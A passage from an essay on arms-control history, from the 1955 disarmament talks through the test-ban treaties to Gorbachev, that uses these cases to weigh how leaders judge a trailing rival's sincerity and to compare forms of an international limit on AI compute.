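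On May 10, 1955, Moscow accepted much of what the West had been asking for. It agreed to Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also agreed that the ban on nuclear weapons would take effect only after governments had made three-quarters of their cuts in conventional forces. It offered international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where inspectors could spot preparations for a surprise attack, and it wanted an early end to nuclear tests.

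The Soviet Union trailed in nuclear weapons and in the bombers to deliver them, but it had the larger army. Equal ceilings would therefore have required it to cut more soldiers. Other Soviet acts that year also suggested that the offer was serious. Five days after making it, Moscow signed the treaty that ended the occupation of Austria, and in August it announced a cut of 640,000 troops.

In September Harold Stassen, the American delegate, placed a reservation on the positions his government had taken on arms levels before the Geneva summit in July. This meant the United States no longer supported the ceilings that the Soviet Union had just accepted.

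Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used declassified American documents to study the talks. He found that the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms by May 1955, but that the United States did not favor an agreement at the time. He concluded that the talks were not a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players would prefer that both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Game theorists call it Deadlock when a player prefers no agreement to one that everybody keeps.

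In the acceptance condition, this makes *G*, the leader's gain from a kept agreement, negative. Suppose *G* is −0.5 and *L*, the loss from being exploited, is 3. Without a side payment, the leader would have to be 120% sure of the laggard's sincerity, which is impossible, so even perfect verification wouldn't help. The laggard would have to offer a side payment worth at least 0.5 or wait until the leader's view of restraint changed.

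### Telling unwillingness from suspicion

A leader that doesn't want an agreement can look just like one that distrusts its rivals, because "we don't trust them" is easier to say in public than "we would rather keep building". One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the leader's objection would still apply if everyone complied. An objection based on fear of hidden bombs would no longer apply, but one based on the leader valuing its lead above an agreement would.

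Britain had two reasons to refuse the Tsar's proposed arms freeze in 1899. Its War Office suspected a ruse, and it also argued that better weapons made wars shorter and more humane, counting 77 years of war in the fourteenth century against 21 so far in the nineteenth. The second argument would have been a reason to refuse even if the Tsar was honest.

Some Americans made the same kind of objection in the 1950s. The New Republic's *When the Big Four Meet* describes critics who opposed talks with Moscow because they wanted the Soviet system to fall, and others who thought talks were premature because America's relative strength was rising. Neither objection depended on the Soviets cheating. These critics were not necessarily the officials who made the decision, so the article is weaker evidence than the documents Evangelista used.

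A leader's response when the laggard accepts its terms can also help show whether the leader is suspicious or unwilling. A suspicious leader will normally keep the concession and ask for better checks. An unwilling leader may have made its offer expecting a refusal, and now has to withdraw it or change the subject. The American record in 1955 looks more like the second. President Dwight Eisenhower said in February that he saw nothing to gain from a ban on thermonuclear tests outside a proper disarmament agreement. In June, according to ICAAD, he approved an interagency group's finding that a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests was not in the American interest except as part of comprehensive disarmament with safeguards. The United States therefore turned down a separate test ban because it wanted a comprehensive agreement, but three months later it withdrew its own terms for that agreement.

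A more charitable reading is that American officials may have decided in good faith that the old terms were unsafe and that inspection had to come first. In its May proposal Moscow conceded that a government could hide bomb production from international inspectors, and control posts at railway junctions would not have found hidden warheads. Eisenhower did propose a new form of inspection at Geneva, the mutual overflights known as Open Skies. But a government with only this worry could have kept its offer of troop ceilings and made it conditional on inspection. Withdrawing the ceilings fits Evangelista's account better. The Soviet history of shifting positions was a reason for caution, but it can't explain why the United States offered less after the Soviet position had improved.

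None of this proves that the Soviet offer was sincere. If the United States would have refused anyway, nobody tested whether the Soviet Union would have let the inspectors in. A laggard in that position can still test whether the leader is willing to agree by accepting its latest public terms in full. If the leader then withdraws them without saying which checks would be enough, more proof of good faith probably won't help. The refusal may not be permanent, though. In 1963 the United States signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain.

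### China's calls for complete prohibition

China denounced that treaty as a fraud. It had no nuclear weapons in July 1963, and it said that in 1959 the Soviet Union had broken a promise to supply the technical data for making them. A ban on most kinds of testing would have made it harder for China to catch up, while the countries that had already tested kept their bombs.

Instead, Beijing called for all the world's heads of government to meet and agree on the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, but it offered no inspection. It also called for four intermediate steps. Taiwan Today, a hostile source, listed three of them: removing military bases and nuclear weapons from foreign soil, creating nuclear-free zones, and banning the import and export of nuclear weapons and of the technical information for making them. The fourth was an end to all tests, including those underground.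 Premier Zhou Enlai sent the proposal to other governments on August 2, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

On October 16, 1964, China exploded its first atomic bomb and that day renewed its call to prohibit nuclear weapons. In Fordham University's text of the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), the government said that it was building nuclear weapons under compulsion and would not have needed them if the United States had not resisted prohibition. Zhou then sent another letter to heads of government. The Press' *Appeal by China* (1964) reported that he repeated a promise that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons.

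China risked almost nothing by making these calls. In 1963 it had no nuclear weapons to destroy, while the United States and the Soviet Union would have had to give up entire arsenals. By October 1964 it had something to give up, but it had just shown that it was going ahead with its weapons program. It could renew the call without giving anything up, so Washington could learn very little from it. Promising not to strike first was also a small sacrifice for a country with hardly any bombs, but China has repeated that promise for decades, which is some evidence that it meant at least this part.

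Washington concentrated on the test. By September 25, officials had circulated a draft program to minimize its impact, according to the editors' notes to Cline's *Memorandum for the Record* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. On the day of the test, President Lyndon Johnson said in his *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device* (1964) that the explosion came as no surprise and that people should not overestimate its military significance. Friendly governments responded more warmly to the proposal for a summit, which never met. President Sukarno of Indonesia expressed full support, according to Chinese instructions in the University of Maryland Digital Archive. Others were slower to reply. The French diplomat Claude Chayet (1964) noted that Romania signed its reply on December 11, four days after Gromyko had spoken at the United Nations, and suspected that the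 Romanians had waited to hear the Soviet view.

Chinese officials later said, in an explanation held by the University of Maryland Digital Archive, that China had tested the bomb to bring about complete prohibition and to break the great powers' nuclear monopoly. A country that wants a ban but thinks nobody listens to the weak has a reason to acquire the weapon before it bargains, but an opportunist would give the same explanation. China could have distinguished itself from an opportunist by offering to postpone its test for a fixed period if others stopped theirs, or by inviting inspectors to its test site. Either would have been a sacrifice, and its leaders may well have thought that the nuclear powers would accept the concession and give nothing in return.

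All four refusals had more than one cause, so the last column gives the one that seems to have mattered most.

| Offer | Who trailed in what | Checks offered | Leaders' reply | Later evidence on motive | Main cause of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms freeze, 1898–99 | Russia, in modern artillery and money to buy it | None | Attended a conference but agreed no arms limits | Ministers wanted to save money; the Tsar was perhaps sincere | The freeze fell on the leaders' advantage |
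| Gromyko plan, 1946 | Soviet Union, in atomic weapons | National penalties first, other measures later | Preferred the Baruch Plan | Stalin followed the talks closely but may not have wanted a deal | The ban came before the checks |
| Soviet proposal, May 1955 | Soviet Union, in nuclear weapons and bombers | International control posts | The US withdrew its earlier terms | Soviet sincerity untested; the US did not favor an agreement | The leader did not want restraint |
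| Complete prohibition, 1963–64 | China, in nuclear weapons | None | The US played down the test; no summit met | China wanted to break the monopoly and said it wanted a ban | The offer cost nothing to make |

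## Choosing what to restrain: the test-ban negotiations and AI

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated for almost five years over a ban on all nuclear tests without agreeing on one. In July 1963 they excluded underground tests and agreed on a treaty after 12 days of talks, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The scope of an offer, meaning the activities it would restrain, can determine whether a leader believes it, because scope affects how much an opportunist could gain by signing and how easily others would notice cheating.

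### A halt just after a test series

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and asked the other two nuclear powers to do the same. Nikita Khrushchev, who had just become head of the Soviet government, argued in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai on the Prohibition of Nuclear Testing* (1958) that fallout was harming people's health and that a ban would be easier to negotiate while only three countries had the bomb. He added that the Soviet Union would no longer consider itself bound by its halt if the others kept testing.

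Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, called the Soviet announcement of a testing halt "peculiar". The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests "of unprecedented intensity", while the United States was about to begin a series it had announced long before. Moscow therefore gave up very little by halting. An opportunist would also have paused then if doing so might shame the Americans into canceling their own tests.

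But Moscow also had a selfish reason to want a lasting ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a State Department letter from that March. Its writers thought the Soviets probably saw a ban as an easy way to stop a fourth country from building the bomb, and as help in resisting Chinese pressure to supply one. A leader can rely on a motive like this more than on professions of peace, because it gives the laggard a reason to keep the ban as well as to propose it.

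Eisenhower suggested that technicians from both sides start work at once on the controls a ban would need. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that he and Dulles agreed the same day that supervision and control in any field would be a step forward.

### Ahead in warheads, behind in missiles

Meanwhile, American officials were working out which test halts would suit them. Dulles enclosed the record of an April 26 meeting with his *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958). According to the record, the president's science advisers expected the United States to lead in warheads after its coming tests, and they thought an inspected halt at that point would serve American interests.

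The advisers wanted a halt to nuclear tests but feared a halt to missile tests, because the Soviet Union seemed to be well ahead in ballistic missiles. If both countries stopped missile tests soon, the Soviets might have a working missile and the Americans might not. The advisers even hoped that a quick move on nuclear tests would make it harder for Moscow to link the two subjects. They were judging the same adversary in the same month, and their views of the two halts differed because of who was ahead in each technology.

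Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Donald Quarles of the Defense Department wanted to keep testing even though they agreed that the United States had the better warheads. They thought the country needed different weapons from the Soviet Union's, such as cleaner warheads for shooting down missiles above American cities.

### How confidence in detection fell

Soviet and Western scientists met that summer at the Geneva Conference of Experts. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified sending inspectors. On August 22, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. All three countries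 hurried through more tests before negotiations opened on October 31.

The American tests included an underground series called Hardtack II. Seismologists judge underground explosions from their shock waves, and the new readings suggested that earthquakes were much harder to tell from explosions than the experts had thought. An Air Force office also reported that small earthquakes were more common than previously estimated. When the Americans announced the new findings in January 1959, the Soviet delegates called them a diversion. The Soviets were right to challenge the numbers, because the Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes happened in the Soviet Union. Its work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

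Then Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, proposed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off inside an enormous cavity. The physicist Robert Bacher told officials in July 1959 that hiding a 10-kiloton test would require a cavity of about a million cubic meters and cost $2 million to $4 million. Bacher thought this impractical, though he admitted the theory had survived severe scrutiny. Two weeks later Eisenhower heard that a muffled 100-kiloton explosion might register as half a kiloton, and that catching small tests could mean inspecting about 1,715 tremors a year. He concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

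*L* in the acceptance condition had risen because American experts now thought that a cheat could get away with more. None of this was evidence that the Soviets were less sincere. A ban on atmospheric tests alone would have avoided the problem, and Eisenhower proposed one in April 1959, but the Soviets insisted on a complete ban. American sincerity was also in doubt. General Gruenther, a former NATO commander, warned that many people thought Washington was using the detection problem as a "device to get out of the negotiations".

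### The moratorium and how it ended

The three powers still refrained from testing for nearly three years under a *moratorium*, a declared stop without a treaty. It had no inspectors, and at the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would hold off voluntarily for the time being. In the spring of 1960 negotiators came close to a treaty that would have left small underground tests to a separate moratorium. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hopes of settling the remaining issues at that month's summit collapsed.

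By the summer of 1961 both governments were thinking about testing again. President John F. Kennedy told his National Security Council in early August that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon", but he worried about the reaction at the United Nations. The Soviet Union spared him the decision by announcing on August 31 that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day.

The White House (1961) called the announcement "primarily a form of atomic blackmail". American intelligence analysts gave more weight to military needs, writing in the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) that Soviet military leaders had been pressing for tests, and that Moscow had probably expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame. A Soviet diplomat told an American colleague that one reason for resuming tests was that the American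 program was more advanced. He counted over a hundred American tests against 70 Soviet ones, though Burr and Montford put the American figure closer to 200. If he was being honest, the Soviets left the moratorium partly because it was keeping them behind.

A country that explodes a bomb one day after announcing its decision must have prepared beforehand. Arms-control specialists call such a rapid return to a restrained activity *breakout*. The United States was less ready. It conducted a 2.6-kiloton underground test on September 15 but didn't resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. By then, the Soviet Union had exploded a 50-megaton bomb.

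The Soviet Union had broken no treaty by resuming nuclear tests, and the United States had already declared itself free to resume its own. But the episode showed that an uninspected halt guaranteed little. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with another uninspected moratorium on underground tests. The United States and Britain rejected the proposal.

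### Three inspections or twenty

To check a complete ban, inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that Moscow accepted this in principle in June 1957 but refused to specify how many visits it would allow. In July 1960 it offered three a year. The Americans and British wanted 20, enough to sample about a fifth of the larger tremors they couldn't identify. They lowered this to as few as 12 in 1961 and then to between eight and ten, as new research showed that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than they had feared.

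The Soviet Union withdrew its offer of inspections in late 1961. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev revived it in a letter of December 19, 1962, but would allow only two or three inspections. He claimed an American negotiator had said two to four would be enough, which the negotiator denied. Kennedy privately authorized a settlement at five. In March 1963, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add any to his offer.

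The treaty was lost over two visits a year, but both governments cared about the visits for reasons besides telling earthquakes from nuclear tests. Eisenhower had wanted inspections partly to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Burr and Montford think other problems would probably have blocked the treaty even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections.

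### What the 1963 treaty left out

On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, space and the oceans, and this time he didn't ask for an underground moratorium. Each side could already detect many tests in those places from outside the other's territory. In 1961, American acoustic sensors had picked up that year's first Soviet explosion almost immediately. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on August 5. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it permits underground tests as long as they don't spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country.

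The narrower scope removed most of the leader's risk. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, had pointed out in 1962 that under such a ban the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Khrushchev no longer had to admit inspectors.

Narrowing the ban didn't guarantee agreement, since the United States had suggested a similar ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962 without success. By 1963 the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and the Soviet Union, which was quarreling with China, could use the treaty to isolate it. These political changes probably explain why the two governments signed in 1963 and not in 1959. Even with better relations, they couldn't agree on a complete ban because Khrushchev still refused inspection.

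The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three powers, which had conducted 231 such tests between 1953 and 1958. A study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

The treaty did little to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford conclude that it helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The Soviet Union reached 715 tests, according to the Arms Control Association (2025), about ten times the number its diplomat had counted in 1961. The American military chiefs accepted the treaty only after the White House met their conditions on further testing and monitoring. Until 1993, the United States also kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests, at a total cost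 of at least $1.6 billion. Excluding underground tests had made *L* very small, but it had also reduced *G*.

### The draft treaty on weapons in space

Russia and China proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The revised draft, which their ambassadors submitted in *Letter dated 10 June 2014* (Borodavkin and Wu, 2014), would ban placing weapons in outer space and using force against other members' satellites. Under the draft, a device is "placed in outer space" if it orbits the Earth at least once, follows part of such an orbit before leaving it, or stays in space permanently. A missile fired from the ground directly at a satellite apparently doesn't meet this definition. Members could therefore build, stockpile and test such missiles, as long as they didn't threaten or attack one another's satellites.

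China had used a missile of this kind in January 2007 to destroy one of its own weather satellites. In September 2014 the American ambassador Robert Wood called the revised draft "fundamentally flawed", as the space journalist Jeff Foust reported. Wood said it ignored ground-based weapons, the most pressing threat to satellites, and that a country could prepare a breakout while still a member. He also objected that it had no means of verification. On verification, the draft says only that checks "may form the subject of an additional protocol".

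The loophole in the 2008 draft would also have permitted an anti-satellite test that the Pentagon was planning, according to the Stimson Center's *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons*. But Russia and China had six years to close it. They said that their 2014 revision took account of other countries' comments, yet Gandenberger (2014), in *Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space*, found no new ban on anti-satellite tests. The Space Review's *The 2014 PPWT* suggested that they mainly wanted to draw attention away from a European code of conduct. In 2018, an American official still dismissed the draft as "hollow and hypocritical", according to AFP's *US dismisses 'hypocritical' draft space weapons treaty* (2018).

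The 1963 treaty also had a large gap, but both superpowers wanted to keep testing underground, and each could detect many of the tests the treaty banned. The space draft left out ground-launched missiles, the weapon that most worried the United States. It also covered objects that are hard to judge from outside, since a spacecraft built to remove debris could disable a working satellite. The United States might have refused any binding treaty, but Russia and China could have found out by adding ground-launched missiles to the ban.

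### Five ways to limit AI

An AI agreement could take at least five forms. In a freeze, no party trains models more capable than those it already has. A fixed cap sets the same absolute limit for everyone, for example on the compute used in a single training run. A ratio limits the leader to some multiple of the laggard's compute. A rate limit restricts how fast each party may advance from its current position. The narrowest option restricts only AI that automates AI research.

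*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a detailed version of the fixed cap. Governments would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold less effective. Barnett thinks some research limits would be necessary if restraint had to last more than a few months.

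A leader that rejects one form of restraint may still propose another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legislation that would pace the frontier and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. He was writing mainly about laws for democracies, so he may not accept the same limits if Beijing proposed them. Still, his position suggests that leaders would be more receptive to a trailing developer's proposal for a speed limit than to one for a pause.

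But a limit on automated research would be hard to check. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a developer could break the rule by running a capable model on a small hidden cluster. Nobody could prove afterward that all copies of the model were gone, either. In this respect, the narrow limit resembles a ban on underground tests. A cap on the largest training runs is closer to the 1963 treaty, because the data centers they need are easier to find.

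The narrow limit would also have to bind both parties. Gan modeled a leader whose researchers had to use AI models from some months earlier while its follower continued at full speed. The chance of a catastrophe rose from 80% to 87%, because the follower narrowed the gap late in development, when the systems were most dangerous. Gan's numbers are all only illustrative, but the danger of slowing down alone at the last stage seems real.

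### A tenfold gap under each limit

Suppose that the leader's largest training run uses ten times as much compute as the laggard's, and that a fixed cap stops the leader there. The laggard can keep growing until it reaches the cap. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, this takes

ln 10 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.5 years

Better algorithms can bring the laggard level with the leader's old models sooner. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, which means that the same result needs only a sixth as much compute a year later. The laggard's effective compute then grows 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold a year, and the time falls to

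ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about ten months

After ten months the laggard can build what the leader had when it stopped, which brings it level if the leader has stopped improving altogether. If the cap leaves the leader free to improve its algorithms, the leader's models will be better by then, and the laggard will need the full 2.5 years to catch up.

It also applies if governments keep lowering the cap to rule out the same capabilities, as Barnett argues they would have to. If the cap had to fall sixfold a year, it would be at 1/36 of its original level after two years. It would reach the laggard's level of compute after ten months, when that level had slightly more than doubled.

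These results assume steady growth and equally good algorithms at the start. They also assume that the laggard can invent or copy the full sixfold improvement every year, and that its largest training run grows in line with its total compute. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold a year, which would give an arrival time of about 14 months, to sixtyfold, which would give less than six months. A chip shortage would matter less. If the laggard's compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would arrive in 13 months instead of ten.

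Dan Wang reported a sevenfold gap in total compute between the United States and China, which allows a rough check of the same arithmetic. If both sides advance 15-fold a year, a sevenfold gap equals a lead of eight to nine months. Wang put the American lead in models at six to nine months, so the calculation is at least plausible, though the match may be luck.

An equal limit on growth rates preserves the ratio between the leader's compute and the laggard's. If the limit is 1.5-fold a year and both parties grow that fast, after three years the leader goes from 10 units of compute to about 34 and the laggard from 1 to about 3.4, so the ratio is still ten to one. A laggard that only wanted to catch up would gain nothing in compute by complying, so it would have less reason to propose such a limit. Proposing one is therefore better evidence of sincerity than proposing a fixed cap, which an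 opportunist could fully obey while catching up.

But a rate limit on compute preserves only the ratio between the leader's compute and the laggard's. If the laggard's algorithms improve faster because it can copy as well as invent, its models will still gain on the leader's. An agreement that fixes the ratio directly has the same weakness. It also slows nobody unless it includes a ceiling, since both parties could increase their compute tenfold and still comply.

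| Limit | Tenfold compute gap if everyone complies | What it leaves free | Who has most reason to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on training | Stays tenfold in training runs | Building data centers, copying, research on algorithms | The leader if it was pulling away, the laggard if it was catching up |
| Fixed cap at the leader's level | Closes in about 2.5 years | All growth below the cap, algorithms | The leader |
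| Ratio of ten to one | Stays tenfold | Joint growth, algorithms | The laggard |
| Equal rate limits | Stays tenfold | Algorithms | The laggard |
| Limit on automated AI research | Continues on its earlier trend | Ordinary training, chip building | Whoever has automated most |

### Why a laggard may reject what a leader would believe

A leader finds equal rate limits believable because they keep the laggard behind, as the laggard can also see. They even lengthen the lead when it is measured in time. Counting only compute, a laggard with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 2.5 years to reach the leader's current level if its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but 5.7 years if it grows 1.5-fold. A sincere laggard might accept this in return for less danger. The Soviet military's impatience in 1961 suggests that it could still have difficulty explaining to its own military and companies why it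 had agreed to stay second.

One possible compromise is to let the laggard's compute grow faster than the leader's. If the leader's may grow 1.5-fold a year and the laggard's may double, a tenfold gap closes in eight years, compared with 2.5 years under a fixed cap. The laggard can still reach parity, but the leader keeps its advantage for longer. Whether the leader would agree depends on how much it fears parity compared with an unrestrained race.

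### How a limit ages

In Gan's model, a halt becomes less safe for the leader as both countries keep installing chips. A follower that starts cheating when the halt begins needs 12 months to catch up, but one that starts a year later needs only 8.61. Inspections that take ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

Negotiators can keep an agreement safe for longer by limiting new chips as well as training, which would slow the growth of compute. In Gan's example, if compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the last date at which cooperation is worth its monitoring cost falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

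An agreement can require work as well as forbid it. If both countries must do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the date moves later, to month 25.5, because a safer agreement is worth more to each country and justifies more monitoring.

The date also depends on how quickly the leader can restart development. In the same model, a two-month delay in restarting brings the date forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The United States took almost eight months to return to atmospheric testing after the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

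## Acting first: how Gorbachev came to be believed

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and in 1988 he said that the phrase belonged to "another time, another era". Between those dates the Soviet Union halted two kinds of weapons test without waiting for an agreement, signed a treaty that required it to destroy more missiles than the United States did, and began to withdraw its troops from Afghanistan. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, made most of these moves, some of which were much more persuasive than others.

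The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). One of the book's three cases is how Americans judged Soviet intentions from 1985 to 1988. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had changed their minds by mid-1988. The intelligence agencies took about a year longer, and Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary until 1987, never changed his mind.

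### A halt in space

The first step came before Gorbachev, in August 1983, when the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov announced a moratorium on launching anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union already had one, a crude device that maneuvered close to a satellite and exploded. The United States was developing a more advanced weapon, a small missile fired from an F-15 fighter. According to Reason's *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs*, Moscow had ignored a 1978 American offer of a moratorium and kept testing. Andropov made his own offer just before the American missile's first scheduled flight tests, when, as in 1958, stopping would hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union.

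Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses a Soviet official's papers to show that the Soviet Union also kept developing new weapons. Two weeks after the second American test in 1984, Moscow began work on an anti-satellite missile for its MiG-31 fighter. In July 1985 it approved a program that included space mines. The moratorium covered only tests, so it did not restrict this work.

The Reagan administration dismissed the halt, but many members of Congress wanted to match it. On June 26, 1985, the House voted 229 to 193 to forbid tests against objects in space unless the president certified that the Soviets had resumed theirs, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 178*. In December Congress banned such tests through the following September. The Air Force then planned to aim its missile at the heat of stars instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue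 ASAT Testing Reported*. By 1988 the administration had given up on tests against objects in space, although the House narrowly declined that year to make the ban permanent.

So Moscow obtained real restraint from the United States while giving up very little. The condition in the House vote suggests that the Soviet halt mattered. Many of those members probably opposed the weapon anyway, but the halt gave them an argument against it. The halt did little to change the views of officials who already distrusted Moscow, which is roughly consistent with the survey experiments by Kertzer and his co-authors.

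### Eighteen months without nuclear tests

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and urged Reagan to join him. He extended the halt several times, and Soviet testing resumed only in February 1987. The United States went on testing throughout, so each extension put the Soviet military at a greater disadvantage. Gorbachev pointed out that nobody can upgrade nuclear weapons without tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

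Outsiders could detect all but the smallest nuclear tests, and Gorbachev even let American scientists set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan. But he could resume testing whenever he liked, and American officials remembered that the Soviet Union had done so in 1961 after an earlier moratorium.

Washington gave two reasons for refusing to join the moratorium. It said that the Soviets were ahead in testing, so a halt would favor them, and that the United States needed tests for its own purposes. White House spokesman Larry Speakes called nuclear weapons "an important element of our deterrent force", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. The second objection would have applied even if everyone in Washington had trusted Gorbachev, so a longer moratorium could not have overcome it.

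In August 1986 American government analysts at FBIS (1986), a service that monitored foreign broadcasts, also judged that the latest extension of the halt seemed "designed primarily to play to West European and U.S. critics". This was a reasonable reading, since America's European allies had already told Washington that they were worried about its opposition to a test ban. An appeal to the leader's critics can still be sincere, but officials are unlikely to see it that way if they feel that someone is trying to bypass them.

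### A plan with a date

Gorbachev's January 1986 plan would have abolished nuclear weapons by 2000. In the first stage, the superpowers would halve their strategic weapons over five to eight years and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. The other nuclear powers would join from 1990, and starting in 1995 every nuclear power would destroy its remaining weapons. The Soviet Union gave up almost nothing by publishing the plan.

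Gorbachev was sincere about the plan, but the Soviet officers and diplomats who drafted it were not. According to the National Security Archive, they thought the United States would almost certainly refuse, which would give Moscow a propaganda victory. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, reasoned that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could make full use of its larger conventional forces. Gorbachev thought the plan might appeal to Reagan, and by adopting it he trapped his own military into supporting deep cuts.

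Weinberger called the plan propagandistic. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the American arms control agency, called it "largely propaganda" meant to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defense research program. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, wrote to Reagan that the proposal was "dangerous" and that a world without nuclear weapons would favor the East. She suggested a smaller bargain, in which the superpowers would strengthen their treaty limiting missile defenses in return for cuts in offensive weapons. The intelligence analysis was more cautious, finding considerable propaganda but judging Gorbachev's ultimate objectives unclear.

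Reagan, who also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, liked the idea. He wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down", and was struck that Gorbachev had named a date. After a meeting where some officials wanted to label the plan a publicity stunt, he wrote that if it was one, the Soviets would reveal it themselves. In his reply, he proposed eliminating medium-range missiles by the end of 1989. Words alone had an effect here because Reagan already shared the goal and because one part of the plan was close to something the United States had wanted since 1981.

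Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik that October, but the talks collapsed when Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev replied that the United States wouldn't even share automated dairy equipment. According to Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), the deal would have needed "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side yet had.

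### Destroying missiles

In 1987 Gorbachev accepted the American position on medium-range missiles. The United States had withdrawn its terms in 1955 once Moscow accepted them, but this time Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side sent inspectors to the other's territory to check. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspection during the talks came from the Soviets.

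Gorbachev also stopped making missile cuts conditional on limits to SDI. Podvig's documents suggest that the Soviets were by then giving up fairly little, though the concession looked large. Two days after Reykjavik, the Soviet leadership asked its military and defense industry for ways to defeat an American missile shield. By July 1987 they had plans for faster-burning missiles, decoys and attacks on the shield's satellites, most of which used proven technology and were relatively inexpensive. The plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate cuts without limits on SDI. The side that is ahead can easily misjudge how much the other side gives up in a concession, because the other side's alternatives are often secret.

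According to Yarhi-Milo, the treaty did a lot to change Reagan's and Shultz's view of Gorbachev, though neither yet expected a real change in Soviet aims. The intelligence agencies still thought that Gorbachev wanted arms control mainly to weaken Western support for new weapons, and that the treaty did not reduce the Soviet ability to wage nuclear war. Weinberger in effect viewed Gorbachev as John Foster Dulles had viewed earlier Soviet leaders. He acknowledged that Gorbachev "gave us precisely the kind of treaty that the President had sought", but still saw no sign that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs.

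Two events unrelated to missiles finally convinced Reagan and Shultz in 1988 that Gorbachev was sincere. Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan in April, which both men took to mean that Moscow had abandoned its claimed right to keep communist governments in power by force. At that year's Communist Party conference, Gorbachev also proposed competitive elections with secret ballots, term limits and independent courts. It would have been strange to make such large changes just to deceive the United States about missiles.

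### Half a million troops

On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, whatever other countries did. The cuts included the forces that Western Europe feared most. The Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. In all, it would remove 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union.

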